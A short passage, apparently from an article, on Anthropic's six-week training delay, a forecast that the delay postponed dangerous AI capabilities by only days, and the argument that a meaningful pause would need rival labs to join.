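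A company can act without an alarm and still not do enough. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and its competitors had not promised to stop. Anthropic was evidently willing to delay training for six weeks on its own, but a delay long enough to matter much would probably require its rivals to pause as well.
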